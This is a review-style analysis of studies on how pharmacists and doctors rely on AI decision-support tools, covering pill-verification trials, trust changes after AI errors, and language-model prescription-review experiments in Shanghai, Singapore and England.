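*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) reports a trial that ran from January to May 2023. Thirty American pharmacists each compared 200 photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures. They had the software's help for 100 bottles and not for the other 100, and the researchers randomised which set came first. Fifteen used the plain display and 15 used the uncertainty display.

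The earlier example about base rates came from this trial. The software wrongly rejected 16 of the 100 bottles and wrongly approved two, so its advice was right for 82. Lester's abstract implies 79, which is the number of bottles whose pills the software identified correctly. The other three held the wrong drug, and the software named a drug that was neither the one in the bottle nor the one prescribed, so its advice to reject them was right by luck.

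| Correct decisions by pharmacists | Bottles per pharmacist | No help | Plain display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, software rejected it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, software approved it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, software approved it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, software rejected it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

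The unaided figures are averages for all wrong drugs and all right drugs, because there was no advice to group them by. They also come from a different set of photographs, so small differences between them and the other columns may not mean much.

Either display made pharmacists more accurate overall than they were alone, and far more accurate than the software alone. They evidently used its advice selectively, because following it every time would have made them right on only 82% of the bottles.

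False warnings clearly made pharmacists more likely to reject correctly filled bottles. They rejected 5.4% of these bottles without help, but when the software wrongly advised rejection, they rejected 18.8% with the plain display and 13.8% with the uncertainty display. These commission errors were much less common than among the Australian medical students, who withheld 64% of the safe drugs named in false alerts. A pharmacist could test a false warning by looking at two pictures on the same screen, while the students had to open a reference and apply it to a patient. The consequences also differ, because a rejected bottle normally just gets another check.

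### A gap of two decisions

Lester concludes that the uncertainty display "acted as a safeguard" against bad advice to approve the wrong drug. The evidence is in the table's second row, where pharmacists were right 83.3% of the time with that display and 76.7% with the plain one. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so the percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

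If all 60 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 percentage points in favour of the plain display to 27 points in favour of the uncertainty display. The real uncertainty is greater, because each pharmacist made two decisions and both groups saw the same bottles. The trial is equally weak evidence that the plain display misled anyone into approving a wrong drug, since pharmacists deciding at the unaided rate would have made about 24 right decisions out of 30, one more than the plain group made.

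The histogram also seems unlikely to have alerted pharmacists to the problem with these bottles. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, which covers the same 30 pharmacists, reports that the histogram showed high certainty when the software approved the wrong drug, so it gave them no reason to doubt the approval.

Pharmacists with the uncertainty display let fewer wrong drugs through, but nearly all of the improvement came when the software was right. After correct warnings, they accepted about 13 of 330 wrong drugs, compared with 27 in the plain group. Including the wrong drugs that the software mistakenly approved, the totals were 18 and 34. But in the same session, the uncertainty group rejected about 86 correctly filled bottles, compared with 52 in the plain group.

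This pattern could arise because the uncertainty display helped pharmacists tell right bottles from wrong ones, or because it made them readier to reject anything. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates the two. It measures how well people discriminate as

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong drugs rejected) − *z*(share of right drugs rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who guessed would score 0.

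| | No help | Plain display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs rejected | 81.2% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Right drugs rejected | 5.4% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| *d′* | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

These scores are approximate because they pool all the pharmacists in each column. They suggest that the software's advice improved discrimination and that the histogram added little. The histogram mainly made pharmacists more cautious. Lester offers a similar explanation, that it introduced doubt, and notes that pharmacists tend to dislike ambiguity.

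More caution may still be worthwhile. Suppose 2% of bottles hold the wrong drug and pharmacists respond as they did in the trial. In 10,000 bottles, pharmacists using the uncertainty display would catch about nine more wrong drugs than those using the plain one and reject about 290 more right ones. That is roughly 32 unnecessary rechecks for each extra error caught, which seems acceptable if the drugs are dangerous. But a pharmacy could perhaps get the same result from the plain display by telling staff to reject a bottle whenever they have any doubt.

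The difference in caution might also have existed before the trial. With 15 pharmacists in each group, two or three unusually careful people could account for much of it. Lester reports the unaided results for both groups combined, so readers can't check whether the pharmacists who got the histogram were already rejecting more bottles without it.

### Where pharmacists looked

Pharmacists in the trial kept examining the pills when software advised them, according to webcam eye tracking reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The advice, when shown, drew between 19% and 26% of their fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The photograph of the filled bottle still drew the most, averaging 4.4 fixations per bottle without help, 4.3 with the plain display and 5.1 with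 the uncertainty display.

Pharmacists did look at things in a different order when they had the AI's help. Without it, they began with the reference picture 74% of the time and usually finished on the filled bottle. With either display, they began with the ticks and crosses about 42% of the time. In the uncertainty group, half of the checks ended on the histogram and a quarter on the bottle. These pharmacists may have used the histogram to decide, but the advice was at the bottom right of the screen, where people reading in the usual order would finish anyway.

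Pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for longer when the advice was wrong, with a median of 1.30 seconds compared with 0.81 seconds when it was right. However, 16 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice in each session were false rejections, and a red cross naturally prompts a second look. The median is therefore very weak evidence of how pharmacists treated the two bottles that the software wrongly approved. Those two are the closer comparison with the medical students, who rarely looked up the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it. Photographs that confused the software may also have been harder for people to judge.

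Tsai and colleagues found that the uncertainty display increased how long pharmacists looked at the filled bottle, from a median of 0.80 seconds to 0.92, and they warn that it could add to mental effort. But Lester found that pharmacists with this display decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with the plain one in all four situations. They were also faster than pharmacists working alone, except when the software rejected the right drug. The plain display saved no time in any situation.

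Both findings could be true. Decisions took about five seconds or more on average, but the typical looking times add up to less than two, so the eye-tracking figures leave out most of the decision time. Some pharmacists may have inspected the pills a little longer and then hesitated less. The two groups also contained different people, and one slow pharmacist among 15 would noticeably raise a group's average time. It is too early to say whether the histogram saves or wastes time.

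### Trust after successes and errors

After every decision, the pharmacists learned whether they had been right and whether the bottle held the right drug. They then rated their trust in the software from 0 to 100. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports that those shown the uncertainty histogram trusted the software more at the end of the session (*p* = 0.04). The researchers used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A standard two-tailed test would have given a *p* value of about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

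Pharmacists can trust software that shows its uncertainty and still reject a bottle it has approved. Those who saw the uncertainty display ended up trusting the software more than those who saw the plain display, but they followed its advice slightly less often. Based on the results in the first table, they agreed with it about 80% of the time, compared with about 83% for the plain display.

With the histogram, trust also rose further when the software approved the right drug and fell further when it approved the wrong one, perhaps because a solid green bar suggested high confidence in the wrong answer. Pharmacists who saw the histogram lost some trust even when the software correctly rejected a wrong drug. In 16 of those 22 cases, the histogram showed a wide spread. One pharmacist reported being "even less trusting of the AI tool" when the boxes were not all green and the histogram had many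 colours.

The trust scale didn't distinguish between trust in the software as a whole and trust in the advice pharmacists had just seen. They may have been rating the advice, and a lower score would then be a sensible response to an uncertain answer. It would be a mistake, though, to lose trust in the software as a whole because it gave an uncertain but correct warning.

In a survey of 99 licensed pharmacists by Megan Whitaker and colleagues, older and more experienced pharmacists were also more inclined to trust automated technology, and those who had worked for more than 21 years had higher trust scores. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026) suggests that experienced pharmacists have grown used to successive generations of pharmacy technology. The researchers proposed that earlier exposure and training could raise trust among younger pharmacists, but a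 survey taken at one time can't show that training would do so.

The survey helps with one weakness of the 2023 trial. The pharmacists with the plain display were older than those in the uncertainty group, with an average age of 43 compared with 36. If older pharmacists trust technology more, the age difference should have raised trust in the plain group, so it can't explain why the uncertainty group had the higher trust score at the end.

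### Advice before the decision or after it

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested two of the arrangements that the focus groups had discussed. Between April and December 2024, 50 pharmacists each judged 300 bottles. For 100 of them, the software's ticks and crosses were visible from the start. For another 100, the software showed nothing unless the pharmacist's decision conflicted with its own, in which case it displayed a message asking the pharmacist to confirm or change the answer. The pharmacists judged the other 100 without help. The display had no histogram, and the pharmacists again received feedback and rated their trust after each bottle that came with help.

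| Average change in trust, in points | Advice shown beforehand | Software challenged the pharmacist | Software silently agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, software right | +2.1 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| Wrong drug, software right | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Right drug, software wrong | −16.0 | −18.1 | −11.1 |
| Wrong drug, software wrong | −12.8 | −9.0 | −11.5 |

The largest loss came after the software gave a false warning to a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a bottle. Kim and colleagues suggest that this mistake is especially noticeable because the pharmacist has already reached the right answer, has to stop and reconsider it, and then learns that the interruption was pointless. If the advice is visible from the start, a false warning is just one of several things to weigh. And if the software gives no warning when a pharmacist wrongly rejects a good bottle, the error is partly the pharmacist's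 own.

The interruption may have annoyed people as much as the disagreement did, and the experiment always combined the two. A version that showed its disagreement in a corner of the screen, without interrupting, would help to separate their effects. The effect of timing was also modest. On a 100-point scale, the drop after a mistaken challenge was only about two points larger than the drop after a false warning shown beforehand. The gap between a challenge and silent agreement was larger, at about seven points, but only 29 of the false rejections coincided with a pharmacist's own mistake.

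Kim and colleagues also report that trust changed by an average of about 16 points after a challenge, six when the advice was visible beforehand, and three when the software stayed silent. Most of this difference comes from how often the software was wrong, rather than from the timing of its advice. According to the published counts, it was wrong in 81% of its challenges but in only 1% of the cases where it stayed silent. Its errors changed trust much more than its successes did, so challenges would have produced larger changes even if pharmacists hadn't minded the interruption.

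It may seem odd that software with 82% correct advice was wrong in four-fifths of its challenges. The reason is that the pharmacists were better at the task, getting about 95% of their first answers right in this part of the experiment. When two checkers disagree, the less accurate one is usually at fault. If the pharmacist is right with probability *h*, the software with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, then

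share of challenges that are right = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

With *h* at 0.95 and *a* at 0.82, about 19% of the software's challenges would be right, which matches what happened. The researchers had chosen photographs that were difficult for the software. On ordinary photographs it was right about 98.5% of the time, and with that value for *a*, about 78% of its challenges would be right. Pharmacists might come to welcome the interruptions if they found that the software was usually right.

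### How many missed errors the software caught

Unlike the Montreal study, the 2024 experiment also allows an estimate of how many errors the software catches after a pharmacist has missed them. The published table appears to have swapped the numbers of false rejections and wrong approvals, because 50 pharmacists with 16 false rejections each should produce about 800, and the table gives that number for wrong approvals. If the two are switched back, pharmacists initially accepted 117 bottles containing the wrong drug, and the software challenged 95 of those decisions (81%).

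The software is a useful backup, but a less reliable one than its overall record would suggest. It detected 93% of the wrong drugs that pharmacists had already caught by themselves, but a smaller share of the ones they missed, probably because some pairs of pills are hard for both people and software to tell apart. When the software misidentified a pill, the drug it named had the same colour and shape as the prescribed one in 93% of cases.

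Pharmacists' trust in the software rose by fewer than three points when it prevented them from dispensing the wrong drug, but fell by 18 when it mistakenly questioned a correct acceptance. Between six and seven useful challenges would be needed to regain the trust lost through one mistaken challenge, and mistaken challenges were far more common in this experiment.

The trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2024), lists accuracy, reaction time and trust as main outcomes, but the 2026 paper reports only trust. It therefore does not show how many of the 95 pharmacists' errors were corrected. Challenges cannot be counted as corrections, because a pharmacist could dismiss the challenge and confirm the wrong answer. The paper also does not show whether more errors are caught by giving advice beforehand or by challenging the pharmacist afterwards.

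Research on other clinicians doesn't settle the question either. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they received advice after making their own first judgement. In another experiment they cite, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because those who had already committed to an answer rarely changed it. A pharmacist who has just pressed "accept" might be similarly reluctant to reconsider, particularly after several false challenges.

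### Whether errors really count for more

Both trust studies report a "negativity bias", meaning that trust falls more after an error than it rises after a success. In the 2024 experiment, trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an error and 3.0 after a success. Kim and colleagues say this confirms that trust is hard to build and easy to lose.

But the ratio would probably be high even for a pharmacist with no such bias. Suppose someone adjusts their trust after each bottle by a fixed fraction *k* of the distance between their current rating and the latest result:

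new trust = old trust + *k* × (result − old trust),

where the result is 100 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. A person who correctly believes that the software is right 82% of the time will have a rating of 82. A success can then raise it by only 18*k*, while an error lowers it by 82*k*, which is 4.6 times as much. This person treats successes and errors by exactly the same rule. Their trust falls further after an error simply because errors are rarer and there is more room below 82 than above it.

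Most of the asymmetry could therefore be ordinary learning on a rating scale with a maximum. The changes in ratings became smaller as the session went on, which also fits with pharmacists gradually learning how reliable the software was. To find a true bias, researchers would have to compare each pharmacist's ratings with what ordinary learning predicts, or test software that is right and wrong equally often.

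The two studies differ on which errors reduced trust most. In the 2023 trial, trust fell more when the AI approved a wrong drug than when it rejected a right one, though the difference was significant only for pharmacists who saw the histogram. In the 2024 study, false rejections reduced trust more. The histogram may explain this, because a wrong approval would have looked less confident without a solid green bar beside it. One pharmacist in the 2023 trial was forgiving of false rejections, saying that AI "should be there as a cautionary tool".

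### From the experiment to the pharmacy

To show pharmacists enough errors of both kinds, the researchers raised the share of wrong bottles to 24% and lowered the software's accuracy in identifying pills from about 98.5% to 79%. They lowered the accuracy by selecting more of the photographs the software had got wrong, without altering its output, so its mistakes were real.

The two changes roughly cancel out in their effect on the precision of the software's rejections. Suppose that 2% of bottles in a pharmacy hold the wrong drug and the software identifies 98.5% of all pills correctly. In 10,000 bottles, it would reject almost all of the 200 wrong ones and about 150 right ones, for a precision of roughly 57%, compared with 58% in the 2023 trial. The figure of about 6% given earlier for a real pharmacy assumed that the software made mistakes as often as it did in the trial.

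The software would reject far fewer bottles in this pharmacy, though: three or four of every 100, compared with 38 in the trial. A pharmacist would see long runs of green boxes, nearly all of them correct, which is when people are most likely to stop looking. The eye-tracking results came from people who had just seen the software make a mistake on almost one in five bottles, so they had good reason to keep examining the pills.

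Wrong approvals would become very rare. If the software misidentified 1.5% of the 200 wrong bottles, it would wrongly approve three bottles in 10,000, even if it always mistook them for the prescribed drug. An average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, according to Lester, so its staff would meet a wrong approval about once every two or three weeks. The true number could be higher if staff tend to pick the wrong bottle for the same reason the software misreads it, which is that the pills look alike.

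Other features of the experiments probably made the task easier than real work. The pharmacists in the 2023 trial sat in a quiet room for about an hour and did nothing else, while those in the focus groups described interruptions, long shifts and heavy workloads. Both experiments also excluded anyone who wore multifocal glasses, as many older pharmacists do, and who might find a small imprint hardest to read. But the task was harder in one respect, because pharmacists could see the pills only from above and could not tip them out or turn them over, which the focus groups had said they would want to do.

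The feedback after each bottle may be the least realistic feature. In a pharmacy, staff usually discover a false rejection within a minute, because they check the bottle again and find nothing wrong. If the software approves the wrong drug and the pharmacist misses it too, they may learn of the mistake only when a patient notices that the pills look different or becomes ill. Pharmacists would therefore learn about the software's false alarms from daily experience but hear of few of its dangerous mistakes, so their trust could remain high even if it made many of them.

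## Pharmacists reviewing prescriptions with a language model

Two junior pharmacists in Shanghai caught 98% of the inappropriate prescriptions in a test set when a language model had checked the prescriptions first, and 55% when they worked alone. They accepted nearly all of the model's correct flags, but also a third of its false ones.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment at Changhai Hospital.

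### From the drug label to the flag

The model was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The hospital ran it on its own server, so no patient data left the hospital's network.

A language model that relies only on its training may produce false information about drugs. To reduce this risk, the researchers built a database from the official labels of 583 drugs. Each entry lists the drug's approved uses, dosage, contraindications (circumstances that rule out its use), interactions, and precautions for particular groups of patients.

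For each prescription, the software looks up the drugs by their code numbers and copies the matching label text into the model's instructions. The instructions also describe the model's role as an adviser and list nine things to check, such as whether the drug suits the diagnosis. The model then reports any problem, with the evidence for it and a recommended action. If the database has no entry for a drug, the software prompts the pharmacist to review it by hand.

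The pharmacist sees each flag with the label text it is based on. They can accept, revise or dismiss the flag, and can add problems that the model did not list.

Without the label text, the model made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions, including 16 invented drug interactions. Adding the text reduced the number to 10, eight of which concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs.

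### More errors caught in half the time

The researchers drew the 213 prescriptions at random from the hospital's outpatient records for October and November 2025. Two experienced pharmacists, who had not seen the results, judged 62 of them inappropriate, and a more senior colleague settled disagreements. In 51 cases a drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, in 11 the dosage was wrong, and in five the patient had been given duplicate treatment. Some prescriptions had more than one problem.

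Each junior pharmacist reviewed about half the prescriptions alone and the other half with the model, two weeks apart. Each prescription was therefore reviewed by one pharmacist alone and by another with the model.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught, of 62 | 34 (55%) | 62 (100%) | 61 (98%) |
| Sound prescriptions wrongly rejected, of 151 | 9 (6%) | 15 (10%) | 5 (3%) |
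| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Average review time | 2.33 minutes | – | 1.12 minutes |

The times leave out the 15 to 30 seconds the model took per prescription, because the researchers ran it beforehand. Even if the pharmacists had waited 30 seconds each time, they would still have saved about 40 seconds per prescription.

The gain in recall is too large to be due to chance, but the pharmacists had a lot of room to improve. They had only one or two years' experience and missed 28 of the 62 problems on their own. Liu and colleagues accept that senior pharmacists might benefit less.

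The task also suited the model, since most of the problems were mismatches between the diagnosis and the drug's label. Doctors may not care much about these mismatches. Those at Shanghai's Eye & ENT Hospital nearly always ignored flags for them, though the flags there were only reminders. The Changhai pharmacists were reviewing old prescriptions, so they could accept a flag without persuading a doctor.

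None of the 213 prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction, so the experiment can't show how well pharmacists and the model together would handle one. The model made false statements about interactions more often than about any other subject.

### Which flags the pharmacists accepted

The pharmacists overrode 11 of the model's 77 flags, or 14%, far below the rates of around 90% for ordinary interaction alerts. Comparing their decisions with the experts' verdicts separates good reliance from bad:

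| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct flags** | 61 | 1 | 62 |
| **False flags** | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The pharmacists accepted 98% of the correct flags and 33% of the false ones, so they were not accepting every flag. But 15 false flags are too few for a precise estimate. If the decisions were independent, the true acceptance rate for false flags could plausibly be from 15% to 58%.

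In the paired reviews, the assisted pharmacists caught 27 of the 28 problems that an unaided pharmacist missed. They missed the other one because they overrode a correct flag.

The harm from false flags was smaller than the table suggests. The pharmacists accepted five false flags, but the published counts imply that in three of those cases the other pharmacist had also rejected the prescription without the model's help. The experts reviewed those three prescriptions again and decided that all were inappropriate after all. On the revised verdicts, the pharmacists accepted only two of 12 false flags, or 17%. By then, however, the experts were no longer blind to the earlier results, so the flags may have influenced them too.

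The pharmacists also had good reason to trust the flags, because 81% were correct. That precision depended on 29% of the prescriptions being inappropriate. Liu and colleagues calculate that it would fall to about 35% if only 5% were inappropriate. In 1,000 such prescriptions, the model would raise about 50 correct flags and 94 false ones. Pharmacists who behaved as they did at Changhai would accept 49 of the correct flags and 31 of the false ones, though in practice they would probably become more sceptical.

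### Prescriptions without a flag

The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the experiment couldn't measure how often pharmacists overlook an error that the model misses. These omission errors were very common among the Australian students when their software failed to flag a dangerous drug. With only 62 cases, the model's true recall could still be as low as 94%.

The pharmacists may have taken the absence of a flag as approval. They could add problems of their own, but they accepted all 136 unflagged prescriptions. The experts agreed with every one of those decisions, but unaided pharmacists had wrongly rejected six prescriptions that pharmacists using the model accepted. If most of those six had no flag, the pharmacists probably examined unflagged prescriptions less critically when they had the model. If the model had flagged the six and the pharmacists had overridden it,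 the difference would not be evidence of less critical review. The published results don't show whether the six were flagged.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved came from having suspect prescriptions marked in advance, and that busy pharmacists may not check the rest carefully enough. They recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

Complete reliance on the model could still be better than no model. If pharmacists accepted every unflagged prescription and 98% of correct flags, then

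share of errors caught = 0.98 × the model's recall.

The junior pharmacists caught 55% alone, so they would do better by relying on any model with recall above about 56%. A pharmacist who catches 90% alone would need one with recall of at least 92%.

This comparison counts all errors equally, however serious they are. The Changhai model also could not detect some kinds of error because it had no information about the patient's allergies, kidney function or earlier drugs. A pharmacist who had stopped checking unflagged prescriptions would miss these errors.

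### Complex patients in Singapore

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave pharmacists a much harder task. They wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 medical and surgical specialties, with 91 errors adapted from real reports. A typical patient had a clinical note and 13 medication orders, compared with two drugs on a typical Changhai prescription.

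Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with output from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the order and the problem, proposed a suitable action and created no significant new risk.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors correctly identified | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Precision | 52% | 35% | 57% |

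Pharmacists using the model identified 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the model alone. But the overall differences between the three ways of working were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38). The experiment included only six pharmacists, so it could easily have missed a real benefit or produced an apparent one by chance.

Ong and colleagues did not report how often pharmacists accepted the model's wrong suggestions, and they left automation bias to future research. Their figures allow a rough estimate. Applied to 91 errors, the model's recall and precision imply that it listed about 133 problems, 86 of them wrong. Pharmacists using the model would have listed about 97 problems, 42 of them wrong. Even if all 42 came from the model, the pharmacists rejected about half of its wrong suggestions. Pharmacists working alone would have listed about 39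 wrong problems, so the model added few to the total.

Pharmacists identified fewer dosing errors with the model (43%) than alone (52%). Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between institutions and that the model had learned from general material. Some pharmacists may have dropped a correct objection because the model did not flag the dose. But the pharmacists reviewed different cases with and without the model, so the dosing errors in the cases they reviewed with it may have been harder to spot.

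At Changhai, by contrast, pharmacists with the model caught all 11 dosing errors, up from five without it. The label text may explain the difference, but supplying text does not always improve accuracy. When Ong and colleagues used search software to give Claude relevant passages from drug information and hospital guidelines, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 51% without them.

### Patient records in English primary care

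A flag can identify a real problem and still recommend the wrong action. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) report many examples in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave the records of 277 patients in north-west England to gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, and had an experienced clinician grade its output.

The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem that needed action. The model flagged all of them, along with 12 of the other 71 patients. But its output was completely correct for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 47%. In many of the other cases, the model found only some of the problems, mixed real problems with false ones, or proposed an unsuitable remedy.

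The researchers identified 178 failures, only 25 of them factual errors. In most of the others, the model misjudged the patient's circumstances or how care works in practice. For example, it treated two strengths of the blood-pressure drug ramipril as an accidental duplicate, when the patient needed both tablets to make up the dose. For a 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment, it correctly flagged the side effects of amitriptyline, but recommended stopping the drug at once instead of reducing it gradually.

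A pharmacist who followed the advice in the amitriptyline flag would have made a commission error, even though the flag itself was correct. Counting accepted and overridden flags would miss this second kind of mistake. A clinician judged that most of the failures would have caused mild harm or none if somebody had followed the advice without checking it, but that 7.5% would have caused moderate harm and one could have caused severe harm.

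Nobody used the model's output to treat patients in the study by Normand and colleagues, so it did not test whether clinicians would accept wrong advice. However, the clinician who graded the output could see it while deciding whether each patient had a problem, which may have influenced those decisions. The clinician found no problem in any of the 59 patients the model had not flagged. Yet when the researchers reran the model on the same records, it flagged such patients 37% of the time.

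Either those later flags were false, or the clinician overlooked real problems after seeing that the model had found none. Normand and colleagues estimate that seeing the output raised the clinician's agreement with the model by at least 7.9 percentage points. They based this on how often the model agreed with itself, which is only a rough guide to how often an independent clinician would have agreed with it. Because the clinician may have overlooked problems the model missed, its 100% recall is less convincing than the same figure at Changhai, where the experts gave their original verdicts without seeing the model's output.

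### Wrong advice in diagnosis

Randomised evidence about wrong advice from language models comes from research on diagnosis, not medicines. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

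Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Half the cases contained wrong advice, so if the groups did equally well on the rest, wrong advice lowered scores on the affected cases by an average of about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better without a model.

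Warning clinicians about the reliability of a model's advice may help them avoid over-relying on it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a colour-coded accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on three other models' judgements. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

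A wrong answer can be harder to reject when it comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they had the chance to revise their own answers.

In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

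A system like Changhai's, which attaches label text to every flag, lets a pharmacist check the model's claim. But a genuine label warning could also make a flag that misapplies it more convincing. For instance, the model might cite a warning about severe kidney disease for a patient who has only a mild form.

### What the literature on pharmacy AI covers

Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found 265 papers that mentioned risks to patients from AI in pharmacy practice. The papers discussed possible harms rather than actual cases. In 181 of them, the discussion was no longer than two sentences, and only 18 devoted at least half their length to risk.

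The most common concerns in the AI literature that Zhang and colleagues reviewed were inaccurate output, privacy and bias. They were surprised to find no mention of alert fatigue or automation bias, which researchers already knew about from older software. They searched in March 2025, too early to find the Changhai and Singapore experiments.

The absence of documented harm is weak evidence that the tools are safe. No patient could have been harmed in the Changhai, Singapore or English studies, because they used old prescriptions, fictional cases and records that had no effect on treatment. In a working pharmacy, staff might record a wrongly accepted flag as an ordinary human mistake unless they kept the model's output.

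### Plans and early use in Singapore

The National University Health System (NUHS), one of Singapore's three public healthcare groups, is preparing to use language models in several hospitals. NUHS (2026) announced four pharmacy tools in July 2026. One, MedVerify, checks medication orders for wrong doses, contraindications and interactions. The tools run in the background or when a pharmacist clicks "Run LLM", according to GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare cluster built four pharmacy AI tools in nine months*.

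In one case, MedVerify recommended rejecting an order that combined the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide with the antipsychotic olanzapine, which together can cause movement disorders. A pharmacist agreed. But GovInsider reported that all four tools were still proofs of concept, and NUHS plans to introduce them gradually from the end of 2027. NUHS has published no figures on how often pharmacists accept or override the tools' output.

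NUHS reports that MedVerify was about 95% accurate in early tests, but this figure is hard to interpret without recall and precision. If 5% of orders had a problem, software that never raised a flag would also be 95% accurate. NUHS pharmacists review almost 6,600 orders a day, so a 5% error rate would mean about 330 wrong results daily.

NUHS says its pharmacists spend 850 hours a week on the tasks that the four tools cover, and that the tools could eventually save up to all of that time. Saving all of it would leave pharmacists no time to check the output. Yet pharmacists told Lianhe Zaobao (*医院用AI简化药务流程 药剂师可专注高值照护*) that the output is only for reference and that they make the final judgement. Checking orders takes them about 310 hours a week, or roughly 24 seconds per order, so they could not save much of that time and still read each order properly.

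Another Singapore hospital, Singapore General Hospital, has used an AI tool for more than a year to identify patients with chest infections who may not need antibiotics. The Tribune's *SGHs AI tool wins international award for improving antibiotic use* (2026), a press release, says that doctors now step in to stop antibiotics in nearly 43% of cases, up from about 15%. It does not describe the tool as a language model. The hospital also went from reviewing about 30% of these patients to reviewing all of them, which may account for some of the increase. The release doesn't say how many patients were taken off antibiotics they needed.

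Tan Tock Seng Hospital's *Integration of AI-powered Co-pilot Tools for Discharge Prescription Processing Efficiency* reports that one staff member became 27% slower with an AI tool. The hospital attributes the slowdown to the extra time new users tend to spend checking their work, and expects this person to speed up with practice. Some of that checking may be unnecessary, but it also protects patients when the tool is wrong. If the staff member does speed up, measuring speed alone would not show whether they had become more skilled or had stopped checking.

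### What stronger models change

The models in the Changhai, Singapore and English studies are much weaker than the best available at the end of 2026. Changhai chose a small model that could run on modest hardware, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. In the English study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.46 on a combined measure of finding problems and proposing remedies, compared with 0.33 for a smaller version of the same model. Current models would probably find more errors in the Singapore study's complex cases and raise fewer false flags.

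*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compares five newer models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. It tests the models alone, not how pharmacists respond to them. Even a better model could not account for an allergy or a treatment goal that is missing from the record.

As models improve, a pharmacist's overrides become less likely to be right. At Changhai, pharmacists' overrides removed ten false flags and one correct one. If a stronger model had raised only three false flags and the pharmacists had behaved the same way, they would have removed two false flags and one correct one. With fewer than about 1.5 false flags, their overrides would have introduced more errors than they removed.

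Better models also make bad reliance harder to study because they make fewer mistakes. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of sound prescriptions, researchers would need about 1,500 sound prescriptions to see as many false flags as Changhai's pharmacists did. Missed errors would be even rarer. If 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate and the model missed 1% of those, pharmacists would have to review about 60,000 prescriptions to encounter 30 missed errors. Researchers will probably have to add false flags and remove correct ones, as Lyell and colleagues did with the Australian students.
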